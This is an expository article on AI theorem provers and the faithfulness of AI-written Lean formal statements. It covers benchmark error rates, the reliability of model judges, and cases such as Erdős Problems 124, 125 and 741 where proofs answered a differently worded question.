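For hard problems, AlphaProof ran the same loop at test time. Gemini wrote variants of the target statement, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and a program made more by altering hypotheses or goals. After up to 15 rounds, one target could have hundreds of thousands of variants. AlphaProof trained on them alongside the target until it found a proof. On 258 past IMO problems, this training raised its success rate from 43.7% to 58.3%. Each of its three solutions in 2024 took two to three days of such training.

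The developers checked the variants only for correct syntax, which was enough because the variants weren't translations of anything. The target statement stayed fixed, and a proof of a variant never counted as a solution.

### Why a wrong translation does little harm in training

Suppose an exercise asks for a proof that n² > n for every whole number n greater than 1, and the translator drops the condition "greater than 1". The Lean version is false, since 1² = 1. AlphaProof soon finds the counterexample, learns a little about disproving statements, and is never given this one again. Or suppose the translator keeps the condition but writes n² ≥ n. This version is true but slightly easier than the original. AlphaProof proves it 12 times in a row and is rarely given it again.

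In both cases, AlphaProof has trained on a real problem, though not the one in the exercise. Hubert and colleagues argue that every translated statement is useful for this reason, whether or not it is faithful, and that some wrong translations are interesting problems. Their results partly support this, since AlphaProof did well on problems that people had formalized by hand even though the translator made many mistakes. But the mistakes used up computing time and changed the mix of mathematics that AlphaProof trained on.

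Suppose someone announces that an AI has solved the exercise, but the Lean file proves n² ≥ n. The kernel accepts the proof just as it did in training, but the announcement is wrong. Training can work despite millions of bad statements because no single one matters much, but a claimed result usually depends on one statement. If that statement is unfaithful, the proof may not support the claim at all.

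Other developers filter their training statements more strictly. ByteDance rewards *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) only for proofs, so any effort spent on a false statement would be wasted. Before training, ByteDance removes every statement that an earlier stage of the model can't prove, along with those it proves too often. This removes false statements and most trivial ones without anyone reading them, but it keeps mistranslations that are provable and moderately hard. Harmonic, the company behind *Aristotle* (2025), goes further by having a model compare Lean proofs with prose proofs, when its data include them, and discard the Lean proofs that don't match.

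### How accurate was AlphaProof's translator?

DeepMind tested the translator on 50 past IMO problems and 50 from the Putnam competition, a hard American contest for undergraduates. The translator submitted one Lean statement per problem, and about three Lean experts judged whether it was correct. The supplement lists the problems, which date from 2000 to 2022 for the IMO and from 1962 to 2022 for the Putnam.

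| | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 problems | 60% | 64% |
| Algebra | 81.3% | 61.9% |
| Number theory | 76.9% | 72.7% |
| Combinatorics | 33.3% | not reported separately |
| Geometry | not in the set | 54.6% |

The IMO percentages correspond to 13 of 16 problems in algebra, 10 of 13 in number theory and 7 of 21 in combinatorics. Combinatorics problems often describe a game or an arrangement in everyday words, and the translator has to write the Lean definitions from scratch.

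These scores are for translations that had already passed several automatic filters. The system generated many candidates, discarded those with syntax errors, translated candidates back into prose to compare them with the original, used AlphaProof for quick attempts to prove or disprove them, and took a majority vote. About two in five of the IMO statements that passed these filters were still wrong.

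That would have been a poor basis for a public claim, but DeepMind gives a different reason for having people formalize the 2024 problems. The two mathematicians it had asked to judge the solutions, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, cared more about whether the system could solve the problems than whether it could translate them. Human contestants also get the problems in their own language.

The work was hard even for experts, whose first attempts at Problem 5, on combinatorics, failed within the first day. As a side experiment, DeepMind ran its translator on the five non-geometry problems. It got Problems 1, 2 and 6 right, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve. The machine translations alone would have given AlphaProof a correct version of every problem it solved, but somebody would still have had to read all five to know which were correct.

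### Problems that ask for an answer

Many competition problems say "find all" or "determine", not "prove". Problem 2 of 2024 asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers (a, b) for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every sufficiently large n. A Lean theorem has to assert something, so the formal version has roughly this shape:

`{(a, b) | the condition holds} = sorry`

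Here `sorry` stands for the missing answer. For each such problem, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, proposed 500 answers. Each answer turned the template into a complete statement, which AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove. The correct answer to Problem 2 is the single pair (1, 1). The wrong answer "all pairs with a = b" fails at a = b = 2, where the greatest common divisor is 2ⁿ + 2, which grows with n. AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. It then attempted full proofs of the remaining statements.

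The published theorem contains this answer, but its proof doesn't show the search that found it. A reader raised this in Wieser's online thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025) and asked whether Lean could formalize the guessing too. Faithfulness depends on the finished statement, so a reader has to check that the condition is right and that the answer doesn't just restate it.

Later systems supply the answer in different ways. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) proposed answers before experts wrote the Lean statements. In *AlphaProof Nexus*, a Google DeepMind framework from 2026, a person writes the Lean file and marks the parts that the AI may edit. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a yes-or-no question of Erdős, where the agent can change the answer to `True` or `False` but can't edit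 the question.

For *Dead ends in square-free digit walks* (2026), AxiomProver, from the company Axiom Math, received a prose question whose answer is a formula that depends on the number base. It worked out the formula and wrote its own formal statement containing it.

### People, repositories and the prover itself

At the 2025 IMO, human experts still translated the problems into formal statements for *Seed-Prover*, which had four solutions by the deadline and a fifth soon after. Harmonic's staff did the same for Aristotle, which also solved five. Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level with proofs in ordinary prose, so they needed no formal statements, but human judges had to check every step.

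*Aristotle* describes translating the problems as the only formalization step done by humans. The system wrote and formalized the many lemmas in its proofs, and it often got them wrong. These errors are safe for the same reason that buggy tactics are: they can't change the fixed target statement, though they may make a lemma useless.

For open problems, developers often take statements from a public repository, usually Formal Conjectures. *Seed-Prover 1.5* took Erdős problems from it, added some from ByteDance's own experts, and dropped those with known errors, such as Problems 74, 590 and 591. AlphaProof Nexus attempted all 353 open Erdős problems then in the repository and solved nine. A repository statement exists before the prover starts, and outsiders can inspect and correct it. It can still be wrong, so experts at DeepMind reread each statement after AlphaProof Nexus had proved or disproved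 it.

The same project had Gemini translate 492 open questions from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number sequences, into formal statements. Before attempting each conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms. People then reviewed only the statements that the agent had proved, so they didn't have to read all 492.

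AxiomProver usually writes its own formal statement. According to *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models*, a 2026 paper that uses the system, AxiomProver produces a file called `problem.lean` if nobody supplies one, and puts the proof in `solution.lean`. The input can be very short. For *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026), it was a prose description of the conjecture and a one-line instruction to state and prove it in Lean. For *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026), it was one file with three theorems and no proofs. In *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials* (2026), the system formalized and proved only six of ten conjectures.

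A program can confirm that `solution.lean` proves the statement in `problem.lean`. But if AxiomProver wrote both files, somebody still has to check whether that statement matches the intended mathematics.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this comparison easy in *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* by printing the formal statement and explaining it for readers who don't know Lean. The statement is an identity from number theory, N(n) = F(n + 1) − F(n), where N counts certain pairs of numbers and F is a sum of rounded-down fractions. They point out that the code uses Lean's natural-number division to round down and subtracts in the integers to avoid truncation. They also stress that AxiomProver formalized only this identity, not the geometric theorems in the paper's title.

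Even so, the Lean statement differs slightly from the paper's lemma. It adds the hypothesis that n + 1 has no common factor with a given odd number k, though, as with Erdős Problem 124, the Lean proof never uses it. The Lean version also covers only natural numbers n, while the paper defines N and F for all integers. Replacing n by n + k leaves both sides of the identity unchanged, so the negative cases follow. Both differences are harmless, but a reader has to understand the identity to see that.

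The authors also wrote a proof in prose, which gives readers a reason to believe the lemma that doesn't depend on the Lean statement. Similarly, for *Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* (2026), Aristotle found the first proofs of some of the results and verified them in Lean, and the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson then studied its arguments and developed new proofs for the paper.

The table lists who wrote the final statement, or what it came from. The text below the table covers Gauss (a system from the company Math, Inc.) and Archon (a formalization agent).

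| System | What it proved or attempted | Source of the formal statement |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof (2024) | IMO problems | Human experts |
| Seed-Prover (2025) | IMO problems | Human experts |
| Aristotle (2025) | IMO problems | Harmonic's staff |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 (2025) | Erdős problems | Formal Conjectures and ByteDance's experts |
| AlphaProof Nexus (2026) | Erdős problems | Formal Conjectures |
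| AlphaProof Nexus (2026) | OEIS conjectures | Gemini |
| AxiomProver (2026) | Research conjectures | Usually AxiomProver |
| Gauss (2026) | Sphere packing in dimension 8 | A repository that people had prepared |
| Gauss (2026) | Sphere packing in dimension 24 | Gauss, working from the original paper |
| Archon (2026) | An open problem in algebra | Archon, working from an AI's prose proof |

The AI system Gauss formalized known theorems about the densest way to pack equal spheres, in about 200,000 lines of Lean. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, note that it had much more human preparation to build on in dimension 8 than in dimension 24. The same system can thus rely on different amounts of human work from one project to the next, so readers can infer little about how far to trust a statement from knowing which system was used.

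### General models take over

Early provers could not write the formal statements they proved. AlphaProof's network takes a Lean goal as input and suggests tactics, so a person or another model has to supply the statement. A general language model can read prose and write Lean, so it can produce both the statement and the proof. By 2026 such models could replace much of the specialized proving software. Tsoukalas and colleagues tested a basic agent in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote Lean code, read the error messages and tried again. It solved the same nine Erdős problems as their full system, which could also call AlphaProof, although it cost more on the hardest ones.

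Ju and colleagues combine two agents. Rethlas, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, looks for a proof in prose, and Archon turns it into Lean. The agents settled a question in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014, with almost no human help.

Machine-written statements still need careful screening. *Euclean* (2026), which describes a system that formalizes geometry problems, reports a test in which Aristotle was given 100 machine-written statements. Aristotle proved 25 that passed screening and left 19 undecided. It had refuted some of the other 56, and the rest had known counterexamples or were trivial because of a bad translation.

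Developers can also instruct the model to formalize statements carefully. *AIProver* (2026), an agent from October, receives a prose theorem with its proof and has to write both the statement and the proof in Lean. Its instructions are to write the statement first, with `sorry` as the proof, and to compile that before proving anything. They also rule out a "provable-but-weakened statement" as an answer.

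## How often are AI-written formal statements wrong?

Researchers have measured errors in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for testing AI provers, and in statements that an AI system has just translated. Benchmark errors distort provers' published scores. Translation errors matter to anyone who relies on a theorem whose formal statement an AI system wrote.

### Benchmarks that people curated

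The benchmark miniF2F has 488 school and competition problems, each with a prose version and a Lean version. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared the two versions of every problem by hand. They found discrepancies in more than half and corrected over 300 Lean statements.

Some of these discrepancies are mild, as when the prose problem is to find a number but the Lean version gives the number and requires only a proof. Others change the problem. In 169 cases the Lean version was easier than it should have been, and the researchers called 81 of these "excessively simplified". A typical simplification drops part of the question or adds a helpful assumption. Another 16 statements could not be proved because of slips such as a missing bracket or the wrong Mathlib function.

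ProofNet contains 371 exercises from undergraduate mathematics. Its formal statements were originally in Lean 3, and other people later ported them to Lean 4, the current version, with few changes. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (2024), Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the Lean 4 entries (31.8%) and released a corrected version called ProofNet#.

*The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (Dai, Yan and Lin, 2026) reports two errors still present among the 186 exercises in ProofNet#'s test half. One exercise asks for a proof that 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is never a whole number. The Lean version instead adds n copies of 1/(n + 2), which gives n/(n + 2). This is obviously not a whole number when n is positive, so the exercise becomes trivial in those cases. When n = 0 the sum is 0, which is a whole number, so the Lean statement is false.

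Software can find some of these errors without human help. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, including miniF2F and ProofNet. The checks produced 4,833 findings, but most are only warnings, for example that a divisor isn't required to be nonzero. The software proved that 398 were defects, typically by finding a counterexample or a contradiction between hypotheses. Half of these 398 are axioms that a prover could cite instead of proving anything, all in one benchmark, ProverBench. Most errors of meaning don't create a provable defect. The software proved only five defects in the original ProofNet, while people found 118 mistakes in its Lean 4 versions.

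*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often careful experts make errors. Over ten months, the team formalized the main theorems of 50 recent papers from the *Annals*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics. The team included mathematicians with Lean experience and reviewed every statement in depth. They then used two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations (22%), which the team confirmed and fixed before release.

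In seven other papers, the models found that the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem gives an upper bound with the factor log ℓ, where ℓ is the size of a certain largest set. If ℓ = 1, the factor is 0 and the bound fails, so the theorem needs the assumption ℓ ≥ 2.

Browning and colleagues also report that the Formal Conjectures project had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations by October 2, 2026, well above the 291 repaired cases in the project's own paper. The number of fixes will keep growing as people find more mistakes, so it is not an error rate.

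### What faulty benchmarks do to scores

An unprovable statement lowers every prover's score. Thirteen of the 244 problems in miniF2F's test half had unprovable statements, so no prover could have scored above 94.7%. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 broken statements from four datasets, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

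Formal statements that are too easy raise provers' scores. Ospanov and colleagues tested five provers on the original and corrected miniF2F, and every one did worse on the corrected version. The best prover, Goedel-V2, fell from 82.0% to 74.2% on the test half, even though it could now solve eight of the 13 repaired statements. Of the 45 oversimplified problems in that half, it solved 42 before correction and 36 after. An older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, fell from 21 to 10 on the same problems.

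The two effects can partly cancel, so a benchmark score may look reasonable even if many of the items behind it are faulty.

Ospanov and colleagues also tested the whole process from prose to proof. One AI model, the Kimina autoformalizer, translated each problem, and Goedel-V2 tried to prove the resulting statement. On the original test half, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the problems, but only 49.2% counted as solved after the researchers excluded excessively simplified versions. More than a third of the accepted proofs therefore proved something much easier than the competition problem. On the corrected benchmark, the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%.

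The paper's abstract describes this improvement as a rise from 40% to 70%, but the 40% matches the result for a different prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which rose to 60%. Human experts had screened the translations against the benchmark's prose problem statements, so much of the shortfall probably came from prose statements that differed from the original competition problems.

### Translations that compile but have the wrong meaning

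Zhang and colleagues measured errors in new translations. They asked eight AI systems to write their 227 textbook statements, which cover algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis, in Lean without proving them. Two language models from different companies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the Lean code with the prose, without a reference translation, and graded the match from 0 to 10. A translation passed if it compiled and both judges gave it at least 9.

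Results for five of the eight systems show how far the two measures can differ:

| System | Compiled | Compiled and passed both judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| Kimina autoformalizer | 33.6% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 28.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| Herald, a specialized translator | 21.6% | 10.1% |

The agent could look up names in Mathlib, ask Herald for a draft, and revise its code after reading Lean's error messages. It produced by far the most good translations, but it also had the largest gap between the share that compiled and the share that passed, at 29.5 percentage points. Gemini's gap was only 1.3 points because most of its attempts never compiled, so a small gap is not necessarily a good sign.

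Human reviewers then checked the judges' verdicts. One read a sample of 70 of the agent's translations that the judges had accepted and confirmed 67 as faithful. Three others read all 67 translations that had compiled but that the judges had rejected, and the majority confirmed 54 as unfaithful. From these two audits, Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the agent's translations that compiled were unfaithful. In a separate test on 59 translations by Harmonic's Aristotle, the judges and the human majority agreed on 54 (91.5%). About 11% of Aristotle's translations that compiled were unfaithful.

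The human labels aren't fully reliable either. On the translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected, any two reviewers agreed only 70–75% of the time, which is not much better than chance. In one case, the textbook says that a nonempty set of real matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib sets the inverse of a non-invertible matrix to 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the Lean hypotheses without containing the identity. One reviewer gave this translation 10 out of 10, and another gave it 2. Checks in Lean later showed that the human majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations, including one that was false because it omitted the condition a ≤ b.

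### Does feedback from Lean help?

Many systems let the model read Lean's error messages and try again. The messages identify problems such as an unknown name or an argument of the wrong type, but not errors of meaning.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with every combination of three tools. Feedback alone raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203 and the number that passed both judges from 45 to 127. However, the number that compiled but did not pass both judges also rose, from 9 to 76, or from 17% to 37% of compiling translations.

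Translations from long runs passed less often. Across the four setups with feedback, 83% passed when the agent finished within two steps, but only 11.5% passed when it took 19 to 24. This may be largely because hard statements take longer, but the agent may also have changed the meaning while trying to remove errors.

Dai and colleagues found a different pattern with a newer model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on the 186 test exercises of ProofNet#. They gave the model up to three retries, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each translation matched the reference version. For code that didn't compile, Claude judged whether it would match with its syntax fixed.

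| Result | One attempt | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Compiles, right meaning | 95 | 131 |
| Compiles, wrong meaning | 16 | 10 |
| Doesn't compile, otherwise right | 61 | 41 |
| Doesn't compile, wrong meaning | 14 | 4 |

Here the share of compiling translations with the wrong meaning fell from 14% to 7%. The number of these errors fell from 16 to 10, a change small enough to be due to chance. Fourteen of the original 16 errors disappeared and eight new ones appeared, three of them in translations that had been right. The two original errors that remained came from the faulty references described above, not from the model's translation.

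Feedback raised the share of wrong translations for GPT-5.2 and lowered it for DeepSeek, most likely because DeepSeek was a better translator to begin with. DeepSeek's first attempts compiled for 60% of the exercises, and most of its failures had the right meaning, so fixing the syntax was enough. Only 24% of GPT-5.2's statements compiled without tools, and many of the rest may have needed more than a syntax fix. The studies also used different judges, and no human expert checked Claude's labels.

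### Why the rates are hard to compare

Error rates depend heavily on how difficult the problems are. Human experts in Ospanov and colleagues' study judged that the Kimina autoformalizer translated 88% of miniF2F's test problems correctly on one attempt. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only 12% of its translations passed. Competition problems mostly use numbers and simple functions, while textbook topology and algebra need much more of Mathlib.

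The choice of judge can also change the result. Ospanov and colleagues report that an automated judge put Herald's accuracy on miniF2F at 97%, while human experts put it at 66%. They conclude that language models are too lenient as judges. However, Herald had up to 128 attempts at each problem, and the experts read only the first translation that compiled. If the automated judge could approve any of the 128, Herald had many more chances to pass. With a single attempt per problem on the original benchmark, the same kind of judge was stricter than the experts, giving Herald 50% on the test half where the experts gave it 55%.

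Dai and colleagues likewise got two very different scores for the same DeepSeek translations. Claude accepted 70.4% of the translations made with feedback, but an automatic measure that compares code structure accepted 44.1%. Much of the difference came from harmless rewording.

Reviewers must also decide what counts as an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a ProofNet exercise about a linear map T from a finite-dimensional space V. The exercise asks for a subspace U of V that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional". The theorem is still true, because one can choose U as a complement of the null space in any vector space, although the researchers say it needs the hypothesis. The Lean version is therefore stronger than the exercise, and a strict reviewer would count that as an error, while a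 more lenient one might not.

Finally, results go out of date quickly. In 2024, Poiroux and colleagues found that GPT-4o translated 31.0% of ProofNet correctly, or 45.1% when their method chose among 50 attempts. Two years later, DeepSeek V4-Pro reached 51% on the test half with one attempt and 70% with feedback. These results came from different judges, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

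### The newest models

Zhang and colleagues also tested two frontier models from late 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt per statement and no tools. Astra's translations compiled for 94.3% of the statements and Opus's for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted translations of 83.3% of all the statements for each model. If its judgments were correct, more than one in ten of the models' compiling translations were wrong.

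Most of the rejections turned out to be mistakes by the judge or problems with the textbook statements. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed all 54 rejected translations and classified only four as translation errors, one by Astra and three by Opus. In the clearest case, Opus had to count abelian groups of a given size, treating groups with the same structure as one. Its code compared the groups using a default multiplication instead of their own, so the count always came out as 1, even for size 4, where there are two such groups.

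The judge, GPT-5.2, was also inconsistent. One textbook statement says that two continuous functions from X to Y are equal if they agree on a dense subset and X is Hausdorff, meaning that any two distinct points have disjoint neighborhoods. The condition should be on Y. Astra and Opus both translated the mistake literally, in essentially the same way, but GPT-5.2 gave Astra a 4 and Opus a 10. In nine pairs, GPT-5.2 gave different grades to translations that Lean proved equivalent.

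Some of this is a matter of arithmetic. Let e be the share of translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful ones that a judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are correct is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

Suppose a judge accepts 10% of unfaithful translations and rejects 10% of faithful ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, the judge rejects 270 of them along with 70 faithful ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them along with 99 faithful ones, so 8% of its rejections are correct. A judge that worked well for older systems can therefore make a much better translator look far worse than it is.

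The confirmed errors amount to 0.5% of Astra's compiling translations and 1.4% of Opus's. The true rates could be higher, because the review missed about one error in six in a test against human labels, and Opus reviewed some of its own work. More importantly, nobody checked the roughly 189 translations per model that GPT-5.2 had accepted. About 4% of the older GPT-5.2 agent's accepted translations were unfaithful. At the same rate, the total error rate here would be around 4–5%. It is probably lower, because a model that makes fewer errors leaves fewer for the judge to miss, unless the remaining errors are also harder to notice. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen these statements in training.

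These are also textbook statements, not research mathematics. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on more advanced material, and GPT-6 Astra completed 281 of 341 tasks (82%). But mathematicians experienced in Lean had written and audited the target statements in advance, so this score measures how well the model proves theorems, not how well it states them. None of these studies gives an error rate for research-level statements written by late-2026 models.

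## Which AI solutions of open problems answered a different question?

When a prover succeeds on a faulty statement of an open problem, somebody may announce a discovery, whereas a faulty benchmark statement only makes the prover's score slightly wrong. Since late 2025, mathematicians have examined several AI solutions of open problems and found that the formal statement, the published question and the author's intention did not all agree. AI provers have encountered all three kinds of fault that *Formal Conjectures* distinguishes: errors in the translation into Lean, source text that left something out, and source text that misstated what its author meant.

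### A trivial proof of Problem 480

On its news page, Harmonic credited a beta version of Aristotle with solving and formally verifying "multiple open Erdos problems". The mathematical physicist John Baez examined the claim on Mastodon and counted three problems. For one of them, Erdős Problem 480, Aristotle found a trivial proof that relied on an error in the formalization.

The error was clearly in translating the problem into a formal statement. Even for Problem 480, the announcement was right that Lean had verified a proof, but the proof did not answer the question Erdős asked.

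### Problem 124 and the number 1

Problem 124 is harder to judge, because Erdős published more than one version of it. It concerns sums of powers. Choose several different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, as bases. Then take any powers of each base, using each power at most once, and add them all up. The bases must satisfy

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1,

as 3, 4 and 7 do, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Is every sufficiently large whole number a sum of this kind?

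The difficulty depends on whether one may use the number 1, which is the zeroth power of every base. In 1996, Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li conjectured that 1 is not needed and that, for any k ≥ 1, the powers of each base d from dᵏ upward are enough, provided that no factor greater than 1 divides all the bases. They proved this for the bases 3, 4 and 7. Erdős asked the question again on his own in two problem collections in 1997, apparently with 1 allowed and without the condition on common factors.

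The 1997 question has a short answer, which applies a known result called Brown's criterion to the powers of all the bases, listed in increasing order. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27. If such a list starts with 1 and no term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list, each used at most once.

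To check the condition, let x be any power in the list greater than 1. For each base d, let dᵐ be its first power that is at least x. The powers of d below x add up to

1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

The total over all the bases is at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x exceeds the sum of the earlier terms by at most 1, and Brown's criterion applies. Without the number 1, the argument fails at the start. The list for bases 3, 4 and 7 then begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and no sum of its terms equals 1, 2, 5 or 6.

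Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, which proved the 1997 version in Lean. Lean users learned of the proof on November 30, 2025, from Nguyễn's Zulip thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025). Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the statement was correct before everyone got too excited, and he suspected an issue with the repository's version. The issue may have been the unintended extra hypothesis that Aristotle's proof never used. Alexeev believed that the Lean statement was stronger than the conjecture on Bloom's website.

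About three hours after the first message, Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But he said it was the easier of two versions, and the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. He thought the solved version was at the level of a competition problem and doubted that anyone had seriously tried it. He had not tried it himself before putting it on the site.

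Terence Tao's description suggests that Erdős didn't mean to ask the easy version of the problem. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as saying that Erdős left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Bloom was less sure. He thought it possible that Erdős knew the easy argument and miswrote the question, but called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which Bloom took as weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

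Erdős's omission of the condition on common factors also slightly favors the easy reading, because the question needs that condition only if the number 1 is excluded. For example, the bases 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 satisfy the inequality, but all their powers from the first upward are even, so no odd number is a sum of them. If Erdős meant the harder question, he forgot both to exclude 1 and to state the condition, in both collections. The evidence doesn't settle which question he meant. Aristotle answered a question that Erdős published, and any fault was in Erdős's wording.

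Solving the easier question did not settle the harder one. A January 2026 copy of the catalogue entry, *Problem #124*, still lists only the case 3, 4, 7 as proved. The same entry contains a misprint, with dᵣ in place of dᵢ in every term of the inequality. No bases satisfy the inequality as printed, because the largest of r different whole numbers from 3 up is at least r + 2, so the sum is at most r/(r + 1), which is less than the required 1. A symbol-by-symbol translation would therefore be vacuous. Human readers easily correct the misprint, and the entry gives the right formula a few lines later.

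Buzzard had also asked for a check that the literature did not already contain a solution. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used an AI agent to address 13 problems marked as open in the catalogue. Nine already had published solutions, and only four of the agent's solutions seemed new. If a problem already has a published solution, its formal statement may be faithful, but the "open" label is wrong. Feng and colleagues attribute the open status of the problems their agent resolved to obscurity rather than difficulty.

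The solution of Problem 728 has a better claim to be complete. Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to produce a Lean proof, which *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) translates into ordinary prose. Sothanaphan describes the problem as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system. That description leaves out Problem 124, which Aristotle had partly solved some weeks earlier.

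### Problems 125 and 741: which density?

In December 2025, Joseph Myers suggested in Nguyễn's thread that somebody run an AI on everything in Formal Conjectures and report all successes, failures and faulty statements. A few months later, AlphaProof Nexus did much of this for the repository's Erdős problems. In two of the problems it solved, the word "density" was ambiguous.

The density of a set of whole numbers is, roughly, the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. If the number of members up to N, divided by N, approaches a limit as N grows, that limit is the natural density. Some sets have no natural density. For numbers with an odd number of decimal digits, the ratio keeps swinging between about 1/11 and 10/11. Mathematicians call the low end of the swing the lower density and the high end the upper density. "Positive density" alone may refer to any of the three.

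Problem 125 is whether the set A + B of all sums a + b has positive density, where A is the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and B is the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their agent first found a proof for natural density. The question was then changed to one about lower density, and the agent answered that too, showing that the lower density is zero.

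This second result is stronger. A set with positive natural density also has positive lower density, so a "no" answer for lower density implies a "no" answer for natural density, but not the other way round.

The proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 and 4 are almost equal, with an arbitrarily small relative difference. Let M be the smaller of two such powers. The digits below the power of 3 contribute at most about M/2 to a number from A, and the digits below the power of 4 contribute at most about M/3 to a number from B. Every member of A + B below M · N therefore has the form M · y + c, where y is a member of A + B below N and c is at most about 5M/6. So the share of numbers up to M · N that belong to A + B is at most about 5/6 of the share up to N. The written proof needs only a factor of 0.99. Repeating the step drives the share toward zero.

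The argument bounds the share only at the sizes it constructs, so the share could rise again between them. Commenters on Bloom's website pointed out that A + B therefore either has natural density zero or has positive upper density and no natural density. If Erdős and his coauthors meant upper density, their question is still open.

The choice of density changes the answer to Problem 741(i). Suppose A is a set of whole numbers and A + A has positive density. Can A always be split into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density? AlphaProof Nexus disproved the natural-density version. Bloom then observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the agent proved that version after the statement was corrected. The lower-density version remains open, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a 2026 benchmark of open Erdős problems.

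| Meaning of "density" in Problem 741(i) | Can one always split A? |
|---|---|
| Natural density | No |
| Upper density | Yes |
| Lower density | Unknown |

The first two answers don't contradict each other. "Density" appears in both the assumption and the conclusion, so changing its meaning changes both, and neither version implies the other.

The proof for upper density divides the whole numbers into blocks, each much longer than everything before it. The members of A in odd-numbered blocks go into A₁, and the rest go into A₂. A₁ + A₁ then contains a substantial share of the numbers so far at infinitely many of the points where an A₁ block ends, and the same is true of A₂ + A₂ where A₂ blocks end. This is enough for positive upper density. The same split cannot work for lower density, because A₁ gains no members during a long A₂ block, so by the end of that block A₁ + A₁ contains only a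 tiny share of the numbers so far.

Vague wording was at fault in both problems, and someone who knew the subject had to choose a meaning. The first proofs were still useful. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the natural-density disproof in Problem 741 as a diagnostic that helped find the right interpretation. Without it, the ambiguity might have gone unnoticed, because the Lean statement was a reasonable reading of the text. But Bloom's reading is a judgment about what Erdős probably meant, and Erdős, who died in 1996, cannot confirm it.

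### Problem 57 on Ben Green's list

Problem 57 on Green's list is to determine whether two spaces of functions on an abelian group (a group where the order of addition doesn't matter) are the same. The functions in both spaces have a certain quadratic structure. AlphaProof Nexus solved a version in which the functions take real values, but Green then told the researchers privately that he had meant complex values.

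The agent could not immediately solve the complex version. A numerical search suggested a counterexample on the group with three elements, along with a linear test that should tell the two spaces apart. The search used approximate arithmetic, so it was not a proof. The researchers therefore wrote a new formal statement that the example disproves the conjecture. The agent proved this statement, so the two spaces differ.

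The intended problem was solved after the correction, but not by the agent alone. Green explained what he meant, the numerical search produced the example, and people wrote the new statement. The case probably belongs with the vaguely worded problems, since it took a private message to establish which functions Green meant. If his list already made this clear, the mistake was in the translation.

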